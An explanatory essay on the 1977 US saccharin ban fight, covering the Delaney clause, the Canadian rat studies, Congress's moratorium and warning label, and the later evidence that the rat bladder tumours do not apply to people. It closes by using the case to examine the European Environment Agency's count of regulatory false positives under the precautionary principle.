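# The 1977 saccharin ban fight as a precedent for precautionary regulation

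## How the ban was proposed and how Congress stopped it

In March 1977 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced that it would ban saccharin, a calorie-free sweetener, from food because rats that ate large amounts of it had developed bladder cancer. Later that year, Congress stopped the ban and required a warning label instead. Scientists later concluded that the rat finding did not apply to people, and Congress removed the label requirement in 2000. The European Environment Agency has since listed only four of 88 alleged cases of regulation against a nonexistent danger as genuine, and saccharin is one of them.

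The case bears on the precautionary principle, the view that scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay action against a serious possible harm. Regulators can make a false positive error, by acting against a risk that turns out not to exist, or a false negative error, by failing to act against one that turns out to be real. The distinction between hazard and risk also came up throughout the 1977 dispute. Hazard is the ability to cause harm under some conditions, while risk is how likely and how large the harm is in actual use. A carcinogen, a substance that can cause cancer, can still pose very little risk in the amounts people eat.

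### The Delaney clause

In 1958, Congress rewrote the law on food additives and shifted the burden of proof to manufacturers, who had to show an additive was safe before the FDA would allow it. Representative James Delaney of New York, who had chaired a House inquiry into chemicals in food, sponsored a proviso on cancer. The proviso, now in Title 21 of the U.S. Code, *Food and Drugs*, reads "no additive shall be deemed to be safe if it is found to induce ...". It also covers additives found to induce cancer in other appropriate tests.

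The clause operates in a short sequence. Researchers test a substance on animals, and the FDA judges whether the tests are sound and whether they show that the substance induces cancer. If the agency finds that they do, the additive cannot count as safe. The FDA may permit an additive only by a regulation setting out conditions of safe use, so there can be no such regulation, and food containing the additive becomes unlawful to sell. All the scientific judgment comes before the finding. Once the FDA has made it, the agency may not ask how much the rats ate, how much people eat, or what anyone would lose by going without. A hazard is enough. (Congress made one exception in 1962, for animal feed that leaves no residue in meat or other food from the animal.)

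The Delaney clause was only part of the FDA's legal case for banning saccharin. The same section of the Code contains a broader test, under which the agency must refuse an additive if the data fail to establish that its use "will be safe". Cummings (1984), in *The Regulation of Artificial Sweeteners*, a doctoral thesis that draws on interviews with FDA staff and company officials, reports that the FDA argued at length that it would have had to ban saccharin under this general test anyway. Most reporters overlooked the argument. The usual account is that the clause left the FDA no choice, and Time magazine said so in March 1977. Before saccharin, the FDA had based most of its controversial decisions on the general provisions and had invoked the Delaney clause only twice, against a packaging adhesive in 1967 and a packaging component in 1969.

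Under the general test, the FDA must consider probable consumption, the cumulative effect of the additive in the diet, and the safety factors that experts apply to animal data. A manufacturer can therefore argue about dose, which the Delaney clause did not allow. Neither test lets the FDA weigh benefits. Companies complained about this in 1977, but according to Cummings, the food industry itself had pressed Congress in 1958 to leave benefits out. The companies feared that an FDA free to weigh benefits would see little reason to approve a new additive that did the same job as an old one.

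### From cyclamate to the April proposal

Cyclamate, a competing artificial sweetener, came into commercial use in the mid-1950s, and for years manufacturers sold it in a standard mixture with saccharin. The FDA banned cyclamate in 1969 after animals that ate it developed bladder tumors. The soft drink companies complained, but they changed their recipes and quickly released diet drinks labeled "cyclamate-free". By 1977 Americans were consuming enough saccharin each year to match the sweetness of 6.6 pounds of sugar per person.

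The FDA had also begun to doubt saccharin's safety. In 1972 it took the sweetener off its list of substances "generally recognized as safe", which manufacturers may use without prior approval, and issued an interim regulation that let them keep using it for a limited time while scientists settled whether it caused cancer. In 1976 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, pointed out that nobody expected an answer before mid-1978, which would stretch the interim period to about six years. Consumer groups and members of Congress were attacking the FDA for responding slowly to hazards in food, so the agency was already under pressure over delays by the time it proposed the ban.

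The FDA acted after a Canadian study showed that saccharin itself, not a manufacturing impurity, had caused the tumors in rats. Sherwin Gardner, the acting FDA commissioner, tried to prevent a panic when he announced the ban. The agency ordered no recall and noted in its statement that people had used saccharin for more than 80 years without known harm. Gardner also offered the reassurance that a person would have to drink 800 cans of diet soda every day for a lifetime to match the rats' dose, a comparison that became the most damaging joke about the ban.

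The FDA's formal proposal, issued in April, was narrower than a complete ban. According to the agency's later description, quoted in *Evidence on the Carcinogenicity of Sodium Saccharin* (Krowech, Faust and colleagues, 2002), it would have ended saccharin's use as a food additive, chiefly in diet sodas, but allowed its continued sale as a table-top sweetener if someone could demonstrate a medical benefit. The Harvard Crimson also reported that over-the-counter sale might be possible, although its headline, *FDA Officially Bans Saccharin as Food*, presented the proposal as final. The exception offered less than it appeared to, because nobody had ever tested whether artificial sweeteners produce measurable health benefits, and the new FDA commissioner, Donald Kennedy, warned that approval of saccharin as a drug would not be automatic.

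### The protest, and the lack of a substitute

Before Congress acted, Time reported that millions of people were stocking up on saccharin, that a man had asked a Houston supermarket owner for 1,000 cases of Sweet'N Low, and that Sherwin-Williams, the only American producer, was running its saccharin plant day and night. In some congressional offices, two of every three letters and calls were about the ban. The American Diabetes Association and the Juvenile Diabetes Foundation testified against it, and their local branches organized letters to Congress. Part of the foundation's objection was that losing diet drinks would set diabetic children further apart from their friends.

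Industry paid for much of this. The Calorie Control Council, a trade association of diet food makers, hired the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton and spent close to a million dollars in less than a month. Its newspaper advertisements told readers whom in Congress to write to, and replaced the figure of 800 cans a day with "over 1250" drinks. Two years later Coca-Cola was telling its bottlers that the rats' dose equaled 1,200 drinks a day for two lifetimes. Bottlers also warned broadcasters that they would lose advertising. Most of these details come from Cummings. The tobacco company Philip Morris funded her research, though nothing in her account flatters industry.

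Why did saccharin provoke a revolt when cyclamate had not? Cummings gives most of the weight to the lack of a substitute. In 1977 saccharin was the only non-nutritive sweetener, and indeed the only artificial sweetener of any kind, on the American market. The next sugar substitute, aspartame, which counts as nutritive because it has a slight caloric value, did not win FDA approval until 1981, or approval for soft drinks until 1983. Dieters in 1969 had lost one ingredient. In 1977 they stood to lose the whole class of product, along with a soft drink business worth over a billion dollars a year. Opinion surveys show how far the mood had shifted:

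| Response | Cyclamate, 1969 | Saccharin, 1977 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Grateful to the government for its protection | 87% | 16% |
| Thought the dangers exaggerated | 18% | 69% |

In 1977, 47 percent of those asked also saw the ban as an infringement of their rights. These figures can't be used to separate the effect of the missing substitute from that of the advertising campaign, because both were present in 1977 and largely absent in 1969. But the campaign probably depended on the missing substitute. In 1969 a company with a "cyclamate-free" drink had reason to welcome its customers' fear of cyclamate, but in 1977 no company had anything to switch to, so the whole industry fought the ban together. The FDA had helped create this situation by removing cyclamate without, in Cummings's view, thinking through what that would mean for a later decision on saccharin.

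Canada responded to the same evidence with a milder rule. It banned saccharin in soft drinks but let pharmacies sell it over the counter, so people could add it to unsweetened drinks themselves. Most American consumer groups would have accepted something similar, but the bottlers opposed it because it would have destroyed the market for soft drinks sweetened with saccharin.

### The 800 cans and the case for the clause

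Opponents of the ban thought the 800 cans showed that the science was absurd. Representative Andrew Jacobs of Indiana introduced a bill for a label warning that Canadians had found saccharin "dangerous to your rats' health". More serious bills would have overridden the ban or let the FDA apply a test of reasonableness to animal results. Between February and October 1977, members introduced 62 bills to amend or repeal the Delaney clause. The main one, from Representative James Martin, had 200 co-sponsors and would have made the FDA consider an additive's benefits before proposing to ban it. None of the bills passed. A Senate aide told Time that members dreaded having to vote on how much cancer to allow in food.

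The consumer advocate Ralph Nader was among the clause's defenders. In *I You're a Saccharin Test Skeptic*, he accused the FDA's leaders of explaining the ban so badly that one might suspect them of wanting the clause repealed. He made ten points, including that more than ten other studies had linked saccharin to cancer in animals, that no study had shown it to help people control their weight, and that the general food law would require a ban even without the Delaney clause. He also argued that scientists cannot establish a safe dose of any carcinogen, and that as little as 1.6 cans of soda a day could be dangerous, based on extrapolation from the animal tests.

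In *Sack Saccharin*, an essay for the radical magazine *Science for the People*, Park (1977) explained the reasoning behind the large doses. If the chance of cancer is proportional to dose, the expected number of cancers is *N* × *k* × *d*, where *N* is the number of individuals exposed, *d* is the dose each receives, and *k* is a constant for the substance. A thousand times as many individuals at a thousandth of the dose would therefore develop the same number of cancers. On this basis the FDA estimated that saccharin could cause about 1,200 cases of bladder cancer a year in the United States. Park called the figure conservative and complained that industry had no interest in "such a precautionary approach".

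The high doses given to the rats were easier to defend than the ridicule suggested. In a population of 220 million, 1,200 cases a year is about one person in 180,000, and no experiment on a few hundred rats at ordinary doses could detect an effect that small. Toxicologists use large doses for this reason, and most substances do not cause cancer even then. The estimate of 1,200 cases was much shakier, because it rested on the assumptions that risk stayed proportional to dose down to the amount in a daily soda and that saccharin affected rat and human bladders alike. Nader defended the second assumption by noting that other chemicals found to cause cancer in animals had later proved to cause it in people. That was a sensible reason for suspicion in 1977, but saccharin turned out to be an exception, so Jacobs's joke about the rats came closer to the estimate's real weakness than the objection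 about 800 cans.

### What Congress enacted

The Senate passed its bill on 15 September 1977 by 87 to 7, and the House passed an amended version on 17 October by 375 to 23. Both chambers agreed to a compromise text in early November, and President Jimmy Carter signed it on 23 November. The resulting *Saccharin Study and Labeling Act* (1977) left the Delaney clause unchanged and made no finding that saccharin was safe.

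The Act's central provision was an 18-month moratorium. During that time, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, the cabinet officer over the FDA, could not revoke the interim regulation that permitted saccharin, or otherwise restrict its sale, solely because of toxic effects shown in studies available before the Act. Those studies included the Canadian rat study, but the FDA could still act on new evidence.

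Congress also ordered two studies and told the Secretary to offer them first to the National Academy of Sciences. One, due within 12 months, was to examine the impurities in commercial saccharin and any health benefits the sweetener had. The other, due within 15 months, covered food policy in general: how well science could predict human cancer from animal tests, what benefits came with foods containing carcinogens, and whether regulators had the legal authority to weigh the risks of such foods against their benefits. The Delaney clause kept the FDA from considering most of these questions.

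In the meantime, from the 90th day after enactment, in February 1978, food containing saccharin had to carry a conspicuous warning near the product's name: "Use of this product may be hazardous to your health ..." Stores had to display a notice with the same information, supplied by manufacturers, and the Secretary could require warnings on vending machines. The Secretary also had to prepare material for stores on the nature of the controversy. If knowledge about saccharin changed, the Secretary could revise or remove the label and the store notice by regulation.

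Most people surveyed in 1977 preferred a warning label to a ban, but the label did little to reduce consumption. Cummings cites surveys in which most consumers said they never read such labels, and sales did not suffer.

### Extensions and repeal

The policy study was delivered in 1979. According to *Focus on...food safety* (1979), the committee recommended replacing the separate rules for additives, contaminants and other categories with a single standard that would grade risks as low, moderate or high. It also wanted regulators to consider benefits. Kennedy replied that saccharin was still an animal carcinogen and that existing law still required the FDA to ban it. Congress did not adopt the proposed standard, but it kept the ban from taking effect.

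Congress extended the moratorium in 1980, 1981, 1983, 1985, 1987, 1991 and 1996, according to a note to the U.S. Code's *Food additives* section. The last extension ran to 1 May 2002. Some extensions came late. The original 18 months ran out in May 1979, and Congress did not renew the moratorium until June 1980, but saccharin stayed on sale throughout. The FDA withdrew its proposed ban in 1991, citing new studies, but Congress still extended the moratorium in 1996.

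Congress removed the warnings in two stages, first the store notice and later the label. The U.S. Congress's *Public Law 104-124* (1996) has one operative sentence, which strikes the store notice requirement, paragraph (p) of the food labeling section. It left the label requirement in paragraph (o) in place, so the FDA's *Food Labeling* rule (1997) revoked only the regulation on store notices. Some accounts date the end of the label to 1996, but the statutes do not support that date.

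Congress ended the warning label requirement in December 2000 through the Saccharin Warning Elimination via Environmental Testing Employing Science and Technology Act, or SWEETEST Act, which it folded into a large spending law. Krowech and colleagues date the signature to 15 December, but the U.S. Code's entry for *21 U.S.C. § 343a* (2023) gives the spending law's date as 21 December. The same law repealed the provisions on vending machines and on information for stores. The moratorium remained in force until May 2002.

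## What the rat studies showed and why the verdict on people changed

D. L. Arnold and colleagues at Canada's health ministry ran the two-generation rat study that prompted the proposed ban. In a two-generation study, parents and then their offspring eat the test substance, so the offspring's exposure begins at conception. The team started with 30-day-old rats, 50 of each sex per group. One group ate an ordinary diet and the other a diet with 5 percent sodium saccharin, the soluble salt that manufacturers put in soft drinks. After the rats bred, the team put 50 pups of each sex per group on their parents' diet for life.

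Krowech and colleagues, who reviewed the evidence for the state of California, report that among second-generation males that lived at least 67 weeks, 8 of 45 on saccharin developed bladder carcinomas, compared with none of the 42 controls. A gap that wide would arise by chance about four times in a thousand. In the first generation, 7 of 38 males on saccharin had bladder tumors, benign or malignant, compared with 1 of 36 controls. This result is less certain. The California reviewers calculated a 0.033 probability of its arising by chance, but the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, put the probability at 0.075 in *Cancer Testing Technology and Saccharin* (1977), above the conventional cutoff of 0.05. The uncertainty about the first generation mattered because someone who takes up diet soda as an adult resembles those rats more than the second generation.

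Two earlier two-generation studies had also found bladder tumors in male rats fed saccharin. Tisdel and colleagues at the Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation found bladder carcinomas in seven males on a 5 percent diet and in no controls, with only 20 rats of each sex per group. In the FDA's study, by Taylor and colleagues, 6 of 23 surviving males on a 7.5 percent diet had bladder tumors, compared with none of 29 controls. Most one-generation tests found nothing, but the Office of Technology Assessment judged that none of them matched the three positive studies in design and that some could not have detected an effect this weak.

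### Why the doses were so high

Researchers used large doses to make up for the small number of rats. If a chemical gives cancer to 1 percent of the rats that eat it, the probability that a group of 50 shows no tumors is 0.99^50, or about 60 percent. Yet 1 percent of 200 million Americans is 2 million people, as the biochemical geneticist William Havender pointed out in *Ruminations on a Rat* (1979). Even if none of 100 rats develops a tumor, researchers can be 99 percent confident only that the true risk is below about 4.5 percent. A typical test with 300 animals already cost more than $250,000 and took at least four years.

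Toxicologists therefore normally include the maximum tolerated dose, the largest amount that does not poison the animals, which for saccharin was 5 percent of the diet. Havender accepted this practice, but he thought there was a serious question behind the public's mockery, which was whether enormous doses can have effects that ordinary doses do not have at all. On average, the rats on the highest doses weighed or gained 10 to 20 percent less than the controls, which suggested metabolic distress. In 1979 he could say only that nobody knew the answer. Later research on saccharin largely focused on that question.

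### From rats to numbers of people

The Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1977 that saccharin caused cancer in rats and was "among the weakest carcinogens ever detected in rats". On a scale of potency that spanned a factor of a million, saccharin fell at the weak end. The office thought it a likely cause of cancer in people too, and worried that even a weak carcinogen could do substantial harm when so many people consumed it. But it found no reliable estimate of how many would fall ill. It collected several published estimates, all based on the two-generation studies and all assuming that 200 million Americans drank one can of diet soda a day and were as sensitive as male rats:

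| How the rats' dose is converted to a human dose | Assumed relation between dose and risk | Bladder cancers per year |
|---|---|---:|
| By body surface area | Straight line | 3,400 |
| By body surface area | Quadratic | 15 |
| By body weight, per day | Straight line | 600 to 1,200 |
| By body weight, over a lifetime | Straight line | 15,000 |

The highest estimate is a thousand times the lowest. The estimates of 3,400 and 15 differ only in the assumed curve relating dose to risk. If a person's dose is 1/*r* of the rats' dose, the person's risk is the rats' risk divided by *r* if the curve is a straight line, or by *r*² if risk rises with the square of the dose. When *r* is in the hundreds, the first result is hundreds of times the second. The 1977 data could not show which curve was right, because clear increases in tumors had appeared only at the highest dose in each study. The FDA's estimate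 of 1,200 cases a year assumed the straight line, which no experiment had yet tested.

Schoenig and colleagues tested it in a 1985 study of more than 2,000 second-generation male rats. The table compares their results, as reported by Krowech and colleagues, with two predictions calculated from the 5 percent diet alone.

| Sodium saccharin in diet | Rats with bladder tumors | Observed rate | Straight-line prediction | Quadratic prediction |
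|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 0 of 324 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 5 of 658 | 0.8% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 3% | 8 of 472 | 1.7% | 7.5% | 4.5% |
| 4% | 12 of 189 | 6.3% | 10.0% | 8.0% |
| 5% | 15 of 120 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 6.25% | 20 of 120 | 16.7% | 15.6% | 19.5% |
| 7.5% | 37 of 118 | 31.4% | 18.8% | 28.1% |

(The California document prints the last observed rate as 37.4 percent, but 37 of 118 is 31.4 percent.)

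The straight line overstates the risk about threefold at the 1 percent diet and more than fourfold at 3 percent. The quadratic does better but is also too high at 3 percent. These results don't prove that saccharin has a threshold, a dose below which it causes no tumors. Five tumors in 658 rats, against none in 324 controls, could be chance or a small real effect. And a 1 percent diet is a huge dose, equivalent by simple proportion to 160 of the notorious 800 cans. But the results do show that the straight line predicted the risk poorly even in rats, before any extrapolation to people.

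Schoenig's team also showed that exposure mattered after birth, whereas Havender had assumed that the danger lay in the womb. None of 122 male offspring developed bladder tumors when their mothers ate saccharin only before the birth, but 12 of 120 did when exposure began at birth, through the mother's milk, and continued for life. The bladder lining grows very fast in a newborn rat. By one estimate, a third of all the cell divisions in the rat's lifetime take place in the first three weeks.

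### Studies of people

Most of the human evidence came from case-control studies, which compare the past habits of people who have a disease with those of similar people who do not. Howe and colleagues published the most worrying one in 1977, based on interviews with 632 Canadians with bladder cancer and 632 neighbors matched by sex and age. Of the 480 men with cancer, 73 had used artificial sweeteners, compared with 47 of the 480 men without it. Men who used sweeteners were about 1.6 times as likely as nonusers to develop the disease (95 percent confidence interval for the relative risk, 1.1 to 2.4). The risk also rose with the amount used.

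Among women the pattern was reversed, with 18 users among 152 patients and 30 among 152 controls. Havender noted that the finding for men rested on a difference of 26 people. A slight mismatch between the groups in weight, income or drinking habits could have produced it.

The National Cancer Institute then ran a larger study, with 3,010 patients and 5,783 controls from ten parts of the United States. It found no overall association. People who had ever used artificial sweeteners had a relative risk of 0.99 among men and 1.07 among women. But heavy users had higher risks among men who smoked more than 40 cigarettes a day and among white women who had never smoked or worked with known bladder carcinogens. These two groups have little in common, and the increase among women contradicts the Canadian result, so chance is a natural explanation. Krowech and colleagues were less ready to dismiss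 these increases. They combined the data on diet drinks and table-top sweeteners and found that relative risk rose from 1.23 at 10 servings a day to 1.70 at 18, although the top group contained only seven patients.

Neither study could exclude a small effect. The FDA's estimate of 1,200 cases a year would have been about 4 percent of the roughly 30,000 bladder cancers diagnosed annually. Havender estimated that the studies available in 1979 could reliably detect saccharin's share only if it reached 10 percent. The Institute's later result for men was still compatible with a 10 percent increase in risk among users. In 1994 Hertz-Picciotto and Neutra calculated that, even if people were as sensitive as rats, drinking more than a dozen diet sodas a day would raise the relative risk only to about 1.1. They concluded that more studies of this kind were unlikely to be worth doing.

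Only one of the studies also examined exposure early in life, the period that had mattered most in rats. It compared Danes born during the Second World War, when saccharin use was high, with Danes born earlier, and found no increase in bladder cancer. But it counted cases only up to age 34, and bladder cancer can take decades to appear.

### How saccharin causes tumors in rats

In 1977 the Office of Technology Assessment wrote that nothing was known about how saccharin might cause cancer. Many carcinogens damage DNA, which is one reason to suppose that even a tiny dose carries some risk. The office commissioned 12 quick laboratory tests for genetic damage. Of the ten that laboratories had completed, seven were negative and three were weakly positive at very high concentrations. Later work found no sign that saccharin binds to DNA in the rat bladder, and researchers began studying the rat's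 urine.

The leading explanation, which Samuel Cohen and colleagues developed, runs as follows:

1. The rat absorbs a large dose of sodium saccharin and excretes it unchanged in its urine.
2. Rat urine can be low in acidity (pH 6.5 or higher), and it is highly concentrated and rich in calcium phosphate and protein. Under these conditions the dose causes solid material, mostly calcium phosphate, to form in the urine.
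3. This precipitate injures and kills cells on the surface of the bladder lining.
4. The remaining cells divide faster to replace them.
5. Each division brings a chance of a copying error in the DNA. Years of extra divisions in human terms, or months in a rat's, eventually produce tumors.

Several experiments support this account. Rats fed the acid form of saccharin have as much saccharin in their urine as rats fed the sodium salt, but their bladder cells do not divide faster. In another experiment, Cohen's team first gave rats a known bladder carcinogen. Of those that then ate 5 percent sodium saccharin, 38 of 39 developed bladder carcinomas. When the researchers added ammonium chloride, which makes urine acidic and prevents the precipitate from forming, the number fell to 11 of 40, about the same as with the carcinogen alone. Even vitamin C had a similar effect, with carcinomas in 30 of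 40 rats given its sodium salt and 16 of 40 given the plain acid.

If this explanation is right, small doses should be harmless because they produce no precipitate and therefore no injury. *Saccharin mechanistic data and risk assessment* (Whysner and Williams, 1996) reported evidence of such a threshold for cell damage and cell division. In the rat strain that researchers studied most closely, cell division increased measurably when saccharin made up 0.5 percent of the diet, but not at 0.1 percent.

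The explanation is also a reason to doubt that the rat results apply to people. In *Saccharin and Its Salts* (1999), the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, judged that the necessary combination of acidity, concentration, calcium phosphate and protein appeared to be unique to rat urine. Mice, hamsters and guinea pigs showed no increase in bladder cell division at doses that produced one in rats. Monkeys that ate saccharin for up to 23 years had no bladder tumors, though the researchers used few animals and a low dose.

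### The reclassifications of 1999 and 2000

In 1987 IARC classed saccharin as "possibly carcinogenic to humans". In 1999 it moved saccharin to Group 3, for substances "not classifiable as to their carcinogenicity to humans", because it had concluded that the rat tumors arose by a mechanism that was "not relevant to humans". It still found sufficient evidence that sodium saccharin caused cancer in animals, and it did not declare the sweetener safe.

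The US National Toxicology Program followed in 2000, when it removed saccharin from the list of suspected human carcinogens, where it had been since 1981. The program conceded that nobody could absolutely rule out a threat to human health, but it no longer thought ordinary use could reasonably be expected to pose one. The program's director, Kenneth Olden, called the original listing "a prudent, protective step", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Saccharin Deleted From U.S. List of Carcinogens*. Congress repealed the warning label requirement later that year.

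In 1997 the program's own scientific advisers had voted 4 to 3 against removing saccharin from its list. Michael Jacobson, director of the Center for Science in the Public Interest, which had opposed the removal, objected again in *Saccharin Should Not Have Been Delisted*. He argued that studies had linked saccharin to cancer in several animal organs, including the lungs and ovaries, and he cited the National Cancer Institute's findings in people. His claim about other organs is hard to sustain, since IARC had found that only the bladder was affected. His doubts about the human evidence were more reasonable, because no study could exclude a small risk.

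### California's doubts

The most detailed criticism of the rat explanation came from Krowech and colleagues in their 2002 draft. They agreed that it was the best-studied hypothesis, but they did not think anyone had proved that the precipitate caused the tumors. Some of their objections were serious:

- Nobody had shown that the precipitate forms in newborn rats, although exposure soon after birth was critical.
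- Most of the urine research used a strain called Fischer 344, while most of the cancer studies used Sprague-Dawley rats. Adult Sprague-Dawleys showed no bladder changes after a year on a 5 percent diet.
- In one study of a third strain, three of 70 males developed bladder tumors even though their urine was acidic, which should have discouraged the precipitate. Three tumors could be chance, but abnormal growth of the bladder lining also increased significantly.
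- A protein found in male rats' urine supposedly helps the precipitate to form. Females lack that protein, yet saccharin also speeds up the division of their bladder cells.

These gaps weaken the claim that scientists fully understand the rat tumors. They are much weaker evidence that people are at risk, because any other explanation would also have to account for why the sodium salt matters and why other rodents show no effect. The draft itself described saccharin as a relatively weak animal carcinogen and left the final judgment to a state committee of experts.

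At its meeting on 17 December 2002, the committee decided that valid testing no longer "clearly" showed sodium saccharin to cause cancer, according to *Sodium Saccharin Delisted from the List of Chemicals* (2003), a notice from OEHHA, California's health hazard office. The state removed sodium saccharin from its list of carcinogens on 17 January 2003. It had removed the acid form in April 2001.

### Saccharin's status now

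The US Environmental Protection Agency removed saccharin from its lists of hazardous substances in December 2010. Makers of low-calorie foods had petitioned for the change in 2003, arguing that the health agencies the EPA had relied on no longer considered saccharin a potential human carcinogen, according to KUNC's *Saccharin sweet now comes without hazardous baggage* (2010).

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) completed the most recent major review in November 2024. In *Saccharin: safety threshold increased*, it concluded that saccharin is safe for people to consume, does not damage DNA and is unlikely to be associated with cancer in humans. It raised the acceptable daily intake, the amount a person can consume daily for life without appreciable risk, from 5 to 9 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The old limit, set in 1995, was still based on the rat bladder tumors, while EFSA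 based the new one on reduced body weight in animals.

The limit rose about 2.4-fold, though news reports said it had almost doubled. The old figure of 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight referred to sodium saccharin and is equivalent to 3.8 milligrams of saccharin itself, while the new figure of 9 refers to saccharin itself. A person weighing 70 kilograms may now consume 630 milligrams a day, the amount in roughly four to five cans of the diet soda that the Office of Technology Assessment had in mind in 1977. EFSA found that Europeans' consumption was below the limit.

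EFSA's review left one concern, about potential impurities from the Maumee manufacturing process. The abstract of the full opinion, *Re-evaluation of saccharin and its sodium, potassium and calcium salts* (2024), identifies that concern but reports none about genetic damage from saccharin or from impurities left by the older Remsen-Fahlberg process.

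## Why the European Environment Agency counted saccharin as a false positive

By 2013, the main health agencies that had listed saccharin as a possible cause of human cancer had withdrawn that classification. That year the European Environment Agency (EEA), which supplies environmental information to the European Union, used the case to answer a common complaint that the precautionary principle leads regulators to act against dangers that do not exist. The first volume of its *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2001, contained only false negatives, such as asbestos. Its editors had asked industry representatives for examples of precautionary action that proved unnecessary, but got none they thought suitable. The EEA acknowledged the gap and devoted the second chapter of volume 2 to false positives.

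In their chapter *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 alleged false positives and accepted four as real, including saccharin. The count first appeared in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (*Risk Analysis*, 2007), in which Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner concluded that concern about false positives was not a reasonable argument against applying the precautionary principle in future.

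### The definition and the 88 cases

Hansen and Tickner call a case a regulatory false positive if regulators suspected a risk and took measures to reduce it, and later evidence gives at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that risk. They took the term "high confidence" from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, which defines it as 67 to 95 percent. Bans, restrictions and labeling requirements count as measures, but ordering more research or adding a substance to a list of chemicals of concern does not.

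To find cases, the researchers searched for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation" and interviewed people in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. Most of the 88 cases came from a few books and reports on health scares. For each case, the researchers looked for reviews by international scientific bodies, then by national agencies, and turned to journal articles only if they found neither. They usually rejected a case when expert panels disagreed, unless most scientists in the field accepted an explanation for the disagreement. That exception matters for saccharin because a minority of scientists still dispute the account of the rat tumors.

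Their list of the 88 cases breaks down as follows:

| Category | Meaning | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---:|---|
| "The jury is still out" | The evidence is uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Real risk | There is evidence of both a hazard and exposure to it | 28 | Acid rain |
| Unregulated alarm | People raised an alarm but no regulator acted | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | Critics dismissed one danger and overlooked others | 7 | Nuclear power |
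| Risk-risk trade-off | Action against one risk may create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | Regulators acted, and the risk was very probably absent | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false positives are also American:

- **Swine flu.** In 1976 the government set out to vaccinate the whole population against an epidemic that never came, and about 40 million people received the vaccine before officials suspended the program over a possible link to a rare nerve disease.
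- **Food irradiation.** The FDA withdrew its permission for irradiated canned bacon in 1968 and was slow to allow other uses, although later reviews found irradiated food safe for consumers.
- **Southern corn leaf blight.** In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected a crop disease to be as destructive as the year before, but the disease returned in a milder form.

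Only saccharin and food irradiation involved limits on a product or a technology. In the 1971 and 1976 cases, the government was preparing for a natural threat, so those cases are poor guides to how often regulators misjudge products.

### A label that was unnecessary but reasonable

Hansen and Tickner count saccharin as a false positive because Congress required a warning label when it blocked the FDA's proposed ban. The ban itself does not count, since their definition requires more than a proposal. Without the label, saccharin would presumably have been classed with the MMR vaccine as an unregulated alarm. Their entry covers only the American label, although Canada's ban on saccharin in soft drinks did take effect and was a heavier restriction.

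Hansen and Tickner think the label proved unnecessary but that Congress was justified in requiring it at the time, because nobody in 1977 could have known that saccharin caused bladder cancer only in rats, or that the mechanism would turn out to be irrelevant to people. Tests on hamsters and a handful of monkeys had found no sign that saccharin caused cancer, but the hamsters had received smaller doses than the rats, and there were too few monkeys to show much. This was weak reassurance against three positive rat studies, so their judgment seems fair.

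However, this judgment is about a label, which left people free to keep using saccharin, and a ban would have needed a stronger defense.

### Lessons from the case

Hansen and Tickner draw seven lessons from the four false positives. One, for which they cite saccharin and swine flu, is that officials and scientists should be open about disagreement and not suggest a false consensus. They argue that disagreement shows decision-makers other ways to read the evidence and other courses of action. In the saccharin case, anyone who saw the full range of cancer estimates, not only the FDA's, would have understood how much depended on untested assumptions.

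They also want regulators to build re-evaluation into their decisions, so that they can change a rule when knowledge changes. The 1977 Act gave the government that power over the label, yet the label stayed for nine years after the FDA withdrew its proposed ban. Congress removed it through a spending bill, a process that allows no inquiries or hearings, according to Packaging World's *Saccharin warning labels removed*. The power to revise a rule is of little use if nobody has to use it. The delay also counts against Hansen and Tickner's suggestion that false positives may do less lasting harm than false negatives because regulators can catch them quickly. The swine flu mistake was obvious within one winter, but the saccharin label lasted almost 23 years.

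Hansen and Tickner also write that food irradiation and saccharin both indicate that a false positive has less impact when other options are available. Food irradiation supports their claim, because food companies could control germs with better hygiene. But saccharin had no substitute on the market in 1977, and the impact was small because Congress kept saccharin itself on sale. Their claim fits the later years of the warning label better, since from 1983 shoppers put off by the warning could buy soft drinks sweetened with aspartame.

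The cyclamate ban of 1969 is a better example of the lesson because companies could comply by switching to saccharin. Regulators have good reason to look for substitutes before they act, since a substitute can limit the damage from a mistaken rule and make a justified one politically possible.

### What four out of 88 measures

Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false positives is "misplaced" and that such errors are "few and far between" compared with false negatives. Four out of 88 is 4.5 percent, but this is the share of critics' examples that proved to be false positives, not the share of precautionary rules that were mistaken. To calculate the latter, someone would have to list all such rules, including those no critic mentioned, and count how many were aimed at risks that did not exist.

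The two figures can be far apart. Suppose critics in each of two countries list 88 rules they consider mistaken, and each group is right about four.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Precautionary rules in force | 200 | 2,000 |
| Rules against nonexistent risks | 60 | 4 |
| Rules on the critics' list | 88 | 88 |
| Genuine false positives on the list | 4 | 4 |
| Share of the list that is genuine | 4.5% | 4.5% |
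| Share of all rules that are mistaken | 30% | 0.2% |

A researcher who saw only the lists could not tell the countries apart. Critics in country A have missed 56 mistaken rules, which could easily happen if few people kept studying the substances after the rules took effect. Saccharin was unusual because it stayed on sale, Congress ordered studies of it, and a large industry had an interest in showing it was safe.

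The comparison with false negatives has a similar weakness. The EEA's editors collected cases in which regulators had ignored warnings, but nobody counted the times regulators ignored a warning and were right. Both collections are useful for studying how mistakes happen, but neither can show which kind of mistake is more common.

Hansen and Tickner suggest that false positives have been rare partly because regulators have concentrated on avoiding them, and because court review, cost-benefit analysis and slow rulemaking discourage early action. This explanation makes their conclusion harder to accept. If it is right, the count may be low because agencies demanded a lot of evidence before they acted. Agencies that demanded less would probably make more of these errors, and a record compiled under the stricter practice could not show how many more.

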